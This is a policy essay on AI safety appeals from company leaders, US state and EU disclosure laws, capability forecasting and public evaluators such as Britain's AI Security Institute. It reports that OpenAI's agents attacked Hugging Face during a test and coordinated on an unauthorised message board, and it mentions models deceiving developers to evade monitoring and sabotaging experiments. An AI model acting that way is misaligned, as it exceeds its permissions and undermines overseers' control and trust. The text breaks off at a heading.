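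On 29 September six AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the accord's main subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

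Three more appeals followed on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact.

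| Appeal | What it asks for | Private knowledge behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 12 September | Outside evaluators inside every frontier developer; shared standards and limits on pace among democracies; coordination with authoritarian governments | How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research |
| White House accord, 29 September | Voluntary controls, audits and board oversight | The companies' own safety records |
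| Amodei, 30 November | Laws on risk assessment, audits, evaluators and pace, with government power to block training or release | The state of Anthropic's security and of its unreleased models |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | Shared limits on capability, with proof of safeguards before each step up | OpenAI's loss figures and its experience with agents escaping a test |
| Hassabis, 30 November | A global pact that humans must always control AI | None cited |

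Amodei's second essay was much more specific than the first. VandeHei and Allen report that he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 84 days apart, so the wait would be about as long as the time between those releases. Anthropic's own voluntary rule sets a wait of only 14 days, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment.

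Altman and Brockman want companies to measure progress by perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is another way of expressing a model's loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a loss of 2.33 has a perplexity of about 10, so it is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones. But a limit on perplexity would miss what a model learns after pretraining. Because of this later training, OpenAI's o1 could be far more capable than GPT-4o with nearly the same loss. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the memo doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. To argue for a particular limit, a citizen would need to know what models at each level can do, and OpenAI knows this much better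 than the public.

### Why Congress didn't act

Missing data explains only part of Congress's inaction. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", while House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. Democrats wanted stronger action. The companies also disagreed with one another. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) describes Senate talks that OpenAI supported but that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared would let the industry police itself.

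Congress has been just as slow where the facts are public. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." A children's online safety bill with support from both parties has repeatedly stalled. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little came of it.

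### Sincere warning, self-interest or advertising?

One reason to take the warnings at face value is that the companies have put themselves at a disadvantage. Anthropic delayed a model, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Some people giving warnings also have little to gain from them. In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, Carson (2026) mentions a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the companies were moving too fast. Carson runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, so he has his own reasons to welcome the warnings.

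Critics ask why the companies don't stop. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but notes that he wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares. The companies answer that if one of them slows down alone, its rivals will carry on, so it will lose its lead and the danger will remain. This is a good reason to want common rules, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should wait only 14 days when it could probably manage a longer delay.

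Trump's adviser David Sacks accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. His strongest point is that fixed costs fall hardest on small companies. Suppose audits and evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year. Anthropic spends that much on computing in about ten hours, but it might be a start-up's entire budget. Sacks thinks the plan would fail completely for the many small, custom models that businesses use.

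A law could avoid much of this problem by covering only the largest developers, but it would then miss the smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, which also worry safety advocates. In either case, the charge of capture is an objection to the proposed rule, and the danger could be real even if the rule suited Anthropic perfectly.

Karpf agrees with Sacks that the proposals favour Anthropic, but wants tougher government enforcement rather than fewer rules. Amodei had compared outside evaluators with supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects badly paid evaluators to apply for jobs at the company they watch, and well-paid ones to depend on money from its backers. He would rather the Federal Trade Commission used its existing powers. In his second essay,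 Amodei asks Congress to make the evaluators compulsory, which partly meets Karpf's objection.

Alarming claims may also be a form of promotion. Quartz said that an earlier warning from Amodei, in January 2026, "also reads as a positioning statement". A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that the product is powerful, and if it gives no evidence, nobody can prove it wrong. By late 2026, promotion was a poor explanation of the warnings as a whole, because AI agents had broken into another company's computers and METR had examined Anthropic's records. The possible promotional motive is still a good reason to distrust dramatic forecasts that don't show how they were reached.

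The promotion doesn't seem to have persuaded the public. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34 percent expected more good than harm.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects from the other side, complaining that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he thinks companies can build AI safely, so anyone who doubts that could accept all his evidence and still find his plan much too weak.

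### Will AI spread slowly anyway?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the whole debate exaggerates the speed of change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them. They argue that even if invention is fast, adoption can go only as fast as organisations, habits and laws change, and that it's slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They would therefore put more effort into making society resilient than into limiting capabilities, and they warn that emergency controls could concentrate power in a few companies.

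Their argument has held up fairly well for everyday use. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65 percent of US adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52 percent in early 2025. That is fast growth, but much of the use may be shallow. In late 2025 only about 6 percent of Americans used AI every day both at work and outside it. The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which amazed mathematicians in November 2026, also doesn't by itself change how a hospital works.

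The argument is weaker for what happens inside the companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had adopted them. Carson notes that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. AI developers also adopt AI unusually quickly in their own research, since they are their own customers. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better computer security, which is the kind of resilience they recommend, would stop most such attacks. But slow adoption by hospitals and factories does not protect the public from a model that escapes during testing.

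### What Americans want

The largest survey comes from one of the AI companies, Anthropic (2026). The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025. Of those surveyed, 71 percent thought the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, with majorities among both Democrats (79 percent) and Republicans (68 percent).

In the survey, 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution. The federal government was trusted by 20 percent and independent experts by 43 percent. People who used AI every day trusted the companies more but wanted government involvement just as much.

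Anthropic wrote the questions and cites the results alongside its own policy proposals, but it had little reason to invent such low trust in companies like itself. Respondents could have taken "involved" to mean anything from funding research to banning models. They also answered before the Hugging Face attack and both of Amodei's essays.

In the Quinnipiac poll, which was independent of the AI companies and published on 30 September 2026, 86 percent supported making the companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Almost three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

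Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports another poll, in which 64 percent held that view. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five differently worded surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one.

These answers show that company leaders who ask for independent checks aren't ahead of public opinion. The public could still be wrong about how dangerous AI is, and it might not accept every downside of slowing down.

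### What people can contest without the data

Much of the argument about AI doesn't depend on company secrets. Unions know how employers use AI at work and can bargain over it. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI to write scripts, without needing to know when the next model would arrive. Journalists can compare a company's statements with its earlier ones and persuade staff to talk. Karpf could ask who would pay the evaluators without seeing any test results.

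Outsiders are much weaker when the dispute is about numbers. A campaigner who thinks that AI has sped up Anthropic's research by a factor of 1.3 rather than 2 cannot show it. Even the public evidence often depends on a company's permission. As Carson points out, METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's discretion, on its timetable and within limits it set. He wants the law to require companies to report such incidents and preserve the records.

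A debate about when AI will reach a given level of ability also leaves out much of what people care about. In Anthropic's survey, people most wanted government action on privacy (56 percent), child safety (52 percent) and liability for harm (49 percent). Rainie and Anderson found that 69 percent expected AI to weaken bonds between people, and 64 percent agreed that it would undermine our sense of purpose by replacing people in most tasks. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent worried more about autonomous agents.

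None of the five principles in Amodei's second essay is specifically about privacy, children or human relationships, though Anthropic has separate proposals on jobs and the economy. A parent worried about a child's chatbot already has a problem, and learning whether superintelligence will arrive in 2028 or 2040 won't solve it. Forecasts are more relevant to job loss, the most common fear in the survey, because workers and governments need time to prepare.

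### Lacking facts and lacking a say

People who complain that AI development is undemocratic may mean that citizens don't know enough to judge it, or that citizens can't affect it however much they know. If Anthropic published all its internal data, the public would be better informed, but Anthropic would still decide whether to train its next model. If Congress gave itself the power to approve every large training run but had no access to internal data, voters would have a say through their representatives, who would have to rely on the companies' forecasts.

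People can have the facts about data centres and still lack a say. Residents can often see what a company is building near their homes, but the White House backed rapid expansion despite their concerns. By contrast, the British committee that asked for METR's redacted evidence could question Anthropic in public but couldn't see what the company knew.

Both companies acknowledge that the decision isn't theirs alone. Amodei wrote in September that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that slower progress would leave more time for public debate. But more time for debate wouldn't in itself give the public a vote. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but the memo doesn't explain how society would do so. Amodei's November proposal goes further, because a government with the power to block training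 could refuse a company that wanted to continue.

Responsibility for this may lie partly with voters, as well as with the companies and Congress. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, six points more than in December 2025, but that Americans still gave AI a lower priority than inflation and the economy. A member of Congress who neglects AI may be accurately reflecting voters' priorities. If so, even full disclosure would produce few new laws until more people were willing to change their vote over AI.

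## What could companies be required to disclose?

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI companies to report to the state every three months on the dangers of using their internal models. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has been able to enforce its rules since 2 August 2026. All of these laws mainly address catastrophic risk. A company can comply with the three state laws without telling anyone how capable its best internal model is, when it will train the next one, or what it expects that model to be able to do.

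### What the state laws cover

California's law, SB 53, was the template for the other two. METR (2026) summarises all three alongside the EU's rules. Most of the state duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a summary of the risk assessments for each new frontier model when they release it.

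| Rules | Who receives confidential reports | Internal models | Company forecasts | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Risk summary every three months | No | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Risk summary every three months | No | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Risk summary every three months | No | 72 hours |
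| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | European AI Office | Partly | Yes, for the next level of risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

In all three states the deadline is 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Three months is a reasonable interval between reports, since time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about 1.8-fold in that time. But SB 53 requires companies to send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use without specifying what an assessment must contain (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company could report that it considers the risk low and leave out the test scores behind that judgement.

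This wording could also discourage companies from looking for risks, because a company that assesses less has less to report. SB 53 limits the problem by requiring large developers to publish how they assess internal use and to follow that plan. A stronger rule would specify which tests companies must run and penalize them for skipping those tests rather than for worrying results.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the internal assessments public. A bill analysis from the California Legislature shows that lawmakers made them confidential and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, about what Anthropic spends on computing in half an hour. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the state's new office share confidential summaries with other public bodies. California's law expressly allows this for incident reports and employees'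 complaints but doesn't mention the quarterly summaries, so California's legislators may never see them.

The computing threshold may leave out important models. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in a single training run. Some of these may still exceed the threshold, because SB 53 counts the original training and any later training together. But better methods will let more models stay below it. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

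The attack on Hugging Face also may not have counted as a serious incident. Nobody died, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, which OpenAI could have disputed. The EU's category of "serious cybersecurity breach" fits the attack better.

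The revenue limit exempts small firms from most of the paperwork. But a start-up with billions of dollars in funding and no revenue could use a frontier model in-house without sending California any quarterly summaries. Spending on computing would be a better test of whether a company can afford to report.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires independent annual audits from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. Auditors can see unredacted documents, though the company may insist that they do so on its premises. But METR points out that auditors check only whether the company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. A company could therefore pass its audit even if its risk assessments were wrong.

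### The EU's forecasting rule

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires forecasts from the companies that sign it, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI but not Meta. Each company must divide every major risk into levels and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The company must give the AI Office the unredacted forecast within five business days of confirming it.

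Outsiders lack this kind of information, but the rule has gaps. Companies define the levels themselves, so forecasts from OpenAI and Anthropic may refer to different events. A company that has already reached its own top level has nothing left to forecast. With its Astra model, OpenAI would be in this position on cybersecurity if "critical" is still the highest level in its rules. A company may also go a year before reassessing its framework, and time horizons could be ten times as long by then. The forecasts concern dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so they wouldn't help a labour ministry plan for job losses.

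It is unclear whether the rules cover internal models. The AI Act's definition leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, which might exclude one like Anthropic's Model 2. But the Code covers a model's whole life, including its development, and its signatories' plans must take account of models they use but have not put on the market. The AI Office could use its new powers to test how far the rules reach.

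Companies may worry that disclosing their forecasts will help rivals, and one answer is to pool the forecasts. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where the Code's signatories considered combining different companies' estimates into a single industry view. Suppose three companies expect to reach a dangerous level in 2027, 2030 and 2033. Publishing the average, 2030, would protect each company's estimate fairly well, but it would suggest that governments had several years to prepare even though one company expected to reach that level in 2027. A regulator could instead publish the earliest date, which matters most, without naming the company.

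### Washington's reporting rule and what replaced it

The US government used to have a stronger right to early information than any state has now. President Biden's order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their planned and ongoing training runs, their protections against model theft, and their safety test results. Illinois later copied the order's computing threshold, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes. In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover training planned for the next six months. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the proposal.

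*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the US government's actions amount to a licensing system in practice. Trump's voluntary framework of June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release, but disclaims any intention to license models. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls (limits on foreigners' access to sensitive technology) to make Anthropic take two models offline from 12 June to 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

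Companies therefore have a strong reason to cooperate, and federal officials may learn a lot about a model in the month before its release. They have no comparable right to learn about a model that a company never intends to release. Outside the companies and the federal government, nobody learns much. The Information reported in November that officials were refusing to explain how the tests work (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of a model's hacking abilities could help criminals. Disclosing which agency runs the tests or how many models have failed them seems less likely to do so.

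### What three bills would let the government learn

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals that were before Congress in early December, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

They differ in how early the government would find out about a new model:

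- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so what the regulator learned, and when, would depend heavily on how it designed the evaluations.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model. The government would see evidence before the public could use the model, but possibly months after the company's staff had started to.
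- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies. They could follow a model while the company was still training it.

The SAFE AI Act would therefore give the earliest warning, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the recent pace, time horizons would become 32 times as long in that period. Congress could require simple reports much sooner, since companies already have most of the data.

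None of the three would override stronger state laws. States have reason to care about this because, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has actively opposed their efforts to regulate frontier AI.

### Test results and training plans

Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues for publishing results when a company discovers a new ability, rather than when it releases the model. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of an AI policy think tank, told Transformer that "the public deserves disclosure closer in time to when the capabilities are noticed". When disclosure has been voluntary, companies have often not published results even by release. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1.

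Immediate publication is sometimes unwise. If a company announced that an unreleased model could design a new pathogen, spies and criminals would learn which model to steal. Biosecurity officials need to know at once, but the public could wait until the company had improved its security. There is much less reason to delay disclosing most abilities, such as writing software or doing accounts.

Planned training runs are probably the easiest thing for companies to report, because companies reserve chips for a large run months in advance and already know roughly when it will start, how long it will last and how much computing power it will use. An early draft of the EU's Code would have required two weeks' notice before training began, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. Competitors could use the notice to time their own releases, so it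 makes sense to send it only to the government.

### Getting honest forecasts

A regulator could require companies to file with it a forecast of each model's abilities before training the model. It could later publish only the size of the errors, as METR could do with Anthropic's private predictions. The public would gradually learn how far to trust each company.

Companies might respond with forecasts too vague to be wrong. A prediction that a model's time horizon will be between 1 and 10,000 hours is almost certain to be correct, but useless. Forecasters have a standard way of scoring ranges that discourages this. For a range that the company thinks has an 80 percent chance of containing the result,

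score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the result falls outside it

and lower scores are better. Suppose the result is 80 hours. A forecast of 50 to 90 hours scores 40, and one of 10 to 400 scores 390. A forecast of 60 to 70 is narrower than either, but it misses by 10 hours and scores 10 + 100 = 110. A company does best on average by giving the range it really believes.

The record would take time to build up. A company whose 80 percent ranges contained the result only half the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting at least eight out of ten forecasts right. At one forecast a quarter, ten forecasts would take two and a half years, so a regulator would want several in each report. The regulator should fine companies for failing to forecast but never for being wrong, because companies that could be fined for wrong forecasts would have lawyers write them.

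### Measuring AI's part in research

In March 2026 Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and what follows from it. For each one they judged how easily a company could collect the data and how sensitive the results would be. These six are among the most useful to a forecaster:

| Measure | How feasible | How sensitive |
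|---|---|---|
| How much less computing power the same test score needs each year | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| How the company divides its computing power between activities | Moderate to high | High |
| Computing's share of all research spending | High | Moderate |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys on how much AI helps | High | Low |
| What AI systems may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

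The staff survey is easy to run and reveals little to competitors, but it is the least reliable measure because people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. How a company divides its computing power is much harder to misjudge. If a growing share of its chips goes to its own AI agents rather than to customers, the agents are probably doing more of its research. But competitors would also most like to know this, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive measures in confidence, possibly publishing only industry totals.

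Several of their other measures concern control rather than speed, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour. A company could report more of these incidents because it monitors better. As with risk assessments, a regulator that penalised companies for high numbers would encourage them to monitor less. Under the EU's Code, reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, and a law on these measures could include the same principle.

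Even good measures would have limits. Chan and colleagues note that most of them record automation that has already happened. AI could also do nearly all of the research but depend on people for one step, such as choosing which ideas to pursue. Progress might speed up dramatically once AI learned that step, even though the measures would barely change. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves, so a firm that feared regulation could understate its figures unless somebody checked them.

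Outsiders can infer a surprising amount from a single number, as Thomas Kwa did in one of METR's *Notes* using Anthropic's figure for code. A regulator with several numbers that constrain one another could infer considerably more.

### Reading an invented quarterly report

Suppose a company has to send a regulator a one-page report every three months, and that its last two reports contain these figures:

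| Item | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of the best internal model | 40 hours | 80 hours |
| Computing power needed for a fixed test score, compared with the previous quarter | 84% | 70% |
| Computing power for training and experiments | 50 units | 48 units |
| Computing power for AI agents doing research | 10 units | 30 units |
| Computing power for customers | 40 units | 42 units |
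| Research staff | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Next large training run | None planned | Starts 1 February, lasts three months, four times the computing power of the last |
| Forecast of next quarter's time horizon (80% range) | 50 to 90 hours | 100 to 180 hours |

The regulator shouldn't rely on the most striking figure, the doubled time horizon, because measurements of such long tasks are so uncertain. The second row is more informative, and shows that the company's methods improved about twice as fast in the fourth quarter as in the third. They became 1/0.84 = 1.19 times as efficient in the third quarter, a pace that would double efficiency in about a year, and 1/0.70 = 1.43 times as efficient in the fourth, which would double it in about six months.

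The regulator can then look for the cause. The company didn't hire more researchers, and it used slightly less computing power for training and experiments, but its AI agents used three times as much computing power as before. The agents are the most likely explanation, though the researchers might also have made one lucky discovery. To check, the regulator could ask how much of the gain came from the single best new technique. If nearly all of it did, progress will probably be slower next quarter.

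The report also gives notice of the next model. If the last large run used the third quarter's methods, the new one should be equivalent to a run 4 × 1.43 = 5.7 times as large. Say the report arrives on 15 January and the company releases the model on 1 August. Under the federal government's voluntary framework, officials would get access to the model on 2 July at the earliest. By then they would have had the report for five and a half months.

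A regulator couldn't tell from this page whether the new model will be dangerous, or whether the company has honestly reported how much computing power went to its agents and how much to its experiments. It could check the total against electricity and cloud bills, but it would need the company's own records to check the split. Reports from several companies would help, because a lucky discovery at one company probably wouldn't explain all of them speeding up at once.

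### Employees, subpoenas and resident inspectors

Employees can reveal what official reports leave out. SB 53 gives special protection to staff who manage risks, if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk. They can report this to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the power to act. Other employees in California are protected when they report that the company has broken the law. Contractors have no such protection because lawmakers removed them from the bill. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), while Illinois requires companies to let staff report concerns anonymously and internally.

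These protections don't suit forecasting very well, because an employee may know that progress is much faster than the public thinks without having seen anything illegal or immediately dangerous. California's law also doesn't list journalists among the people staff can safely tell, so employees who described their fears about unreleased models to Axios in November may have been taking a risk. METR thinks Illinois's law might protect disclosures to the press, but only about violations of that law. Legislators could extend protection to employees who tell a regulator that their company's public account of its progress is misleading.

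Authorities can also demand documents. According to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026), the Federal Trade Commission reportedly asked both companies for records on incidents, safeguards and privacy. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A subpoena can obtain evidence that a company would never volunteer, but officials first have to know roughly what to ask for. The FTC is investigating possible consumer protection violations, so its subpoenas may produce a thorough account of what went wrong in 2026 but very little about what the companies expect in 2027.

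Embedded evaluators would avoid this problem because they can notice things nobody thought to ask about. The main worry is that they might not stay independent, especially if the company can end their access, as it can with METR. One model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, pays them itself and rotates them between plants every few years so that they don't become too close to the operators. AI inspectors would be harder to recruit because the companies they inspected could offer them far higher salaries. The inspectors would also know valuable secrets, so a law might need to bar them from joining a competitor of the company they inspected for a year or two.

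### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose facts that would matter to a reasonable investor, and investors can sue over false statements. These rules can bring out information that no AI law requires, such as Anthropic's statement in its filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI that accelerates research. Chan and colleagues quote the version in force in the spring, which referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

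The policy applies if the company either observes such an acceleration or expects one, and Anthropic explained that it had relied on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". The filing was therefore a forecast, though a hurried reader could think Anthropic had already measured the acceleration. Anthropic told investors that it expected its future models to pass an important level, but it didn't say which model would do so, by what date or with what probability.

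Forecasters would learn much more if companies had to answer those three questions whenever they announced that they had met a threshold. Companies would also need to define their thresholds in comparable ways. OpenAI's "high" level for self-improvement, for example, describes a model that gives every researcher the equivalent of a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. If another company defines its threshold differently, one of them could meet its threshold a year before the other even though both are making the same progress.

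Securities law can't replace a reporting rule, because it is meant to protect investors. Information could matter greatly to the public but hardly affect the share price, and privately owned companies don't have to publish securities filings.

### Who should see what

Much of the argument about secrecy goes away if different people see different things. A tiered system might look like this:

| Information | Government | Vetted researchers | Public |
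|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test results | In full, at once | In full, after a short delay | Main scores, after a few months |
| Planned training runs | Date and size, in advance | After the run | Rough size, after release |
| Company forecasts | At once | After the result | How large the errors were |
| AI's part in research | Each company's figures | Each company's figures, after a delay | Industry totals |
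| Training methods | Only if an inspection needs them | No | No |

Vetted researchers are important because a government may lack the staff to interpret what it receives, or may prefer not to publish an awkward conclusion. Other fields already give such researchers access. The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers analyse confidential business records in secure rooms, checks their results before release, and can have them prosecuted for leaking. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators decide which researchers qualify for access to online platforms' data, rather than the platforms themselves. AI companies shouldn't decide which researchers get access either, because they could exclude their critics.

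Collecting secrets in a government office creates a new target for hackers. The figures would also be worth a lot to stock traders, now that Anthropic is a public company. Regulators could reduce the damage from a leak by collecting measurements rather than methods, and by reading the most sensitive documents at the company's offices, as Illinois's auditors may have to. METR's experience with redactions suggests the rules should also make companies justify each item they withhold from the public. All three state laws allow redactions in published documents but make companies describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

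The public would still get the figures late. At the recent pace of progress, a six-month-old figure understates the best current time horizon by a factor of about three. But it would show whether a company's statements about its progress half a year earlier were honest, while the people who made them were still around to answer for them.

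## Which public and independent institutions could do the forecasting?

Even if companies had to report their internal test results every quarter, somebody would still have to turn the figures into a forecast and put it in front of people who can act on it. An institution that did this for the public would need to pass four tests:

- It can see evidence from inside the companies, including results for unreleased models.
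- Its staff have the technical skill to test models and the separate skill of making accurate predictions.
- Neither the companies nor a government can decide what it concludes or publishes.
- It has a route into decisions, so that a minister, regulator or legislature has to consider its findings.

No existing institution passes all four.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) probably comes closest to being able to do the forecasting. It had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has recruited leading specialists despite paying less than companies do, and that other countries' institutes use its testing software.

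AISI also published its first analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. It found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. One of these trends, in hacking, soon sped up. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how AISI measures time horizons on hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. In November 2025 it estimated that the 80 percent time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially beat that trend as well. Extending the first trend for a year gives a time horizon 2.8 times as long, while extending the second gives one 5.9 times as long.

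AISI stresses that its curve isn't a prediction, but anyone making one would want to start from the curve, and few other public bodies could have produced it.

There is also some evidence that AISI influences decisions. In late November its directors briefed Burnham on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes their view that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months". On 30 November Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee. The same day he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We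 need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). AISI will draft standards for the other countries to discuss.

It isn't clear how much of this was due to the letter. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days earlier, and Britain's work and pensions ministry had just had to take services offline because of a cyberattack that he thought AI had assisted. But he could compare what the company leaders told him with the views of officials who had tested the models themselves.

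AISI's main weakness is that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that after the White House asked in September for new models to be held back, it took 17 days to restore AISI's access. That delay did little harm by itself, since a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by only about 11 percent in 17 days, but a longer delay could leave AISI describing last year's models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British policy.

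### The American and European evaluators

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also relies on agreements with developers. Its predecessor signed the first ones, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. One of CAISI's best-known publications, a September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, found that they trailed American models in performance and security. It compared models that anyone could already use, so it didn't forecast anything. The results also suited the administration's trade policy. That doesn't make them wrong, but a forecast that embarrassed the administration would be a better test of CAISI's independence.

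The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position, because it can demand access to models and receives forecasts from the companies that signed its Code of Practice. It also enforces the law itself, so it doesn't have to persuade another agency to act. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and the office may then investigate. But it has too few staff, and it doesn't seem to have published any capability forecasts of its own. Summarising the companies' forecasts each year, without naming the companies, would be a useful start.

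### International panels

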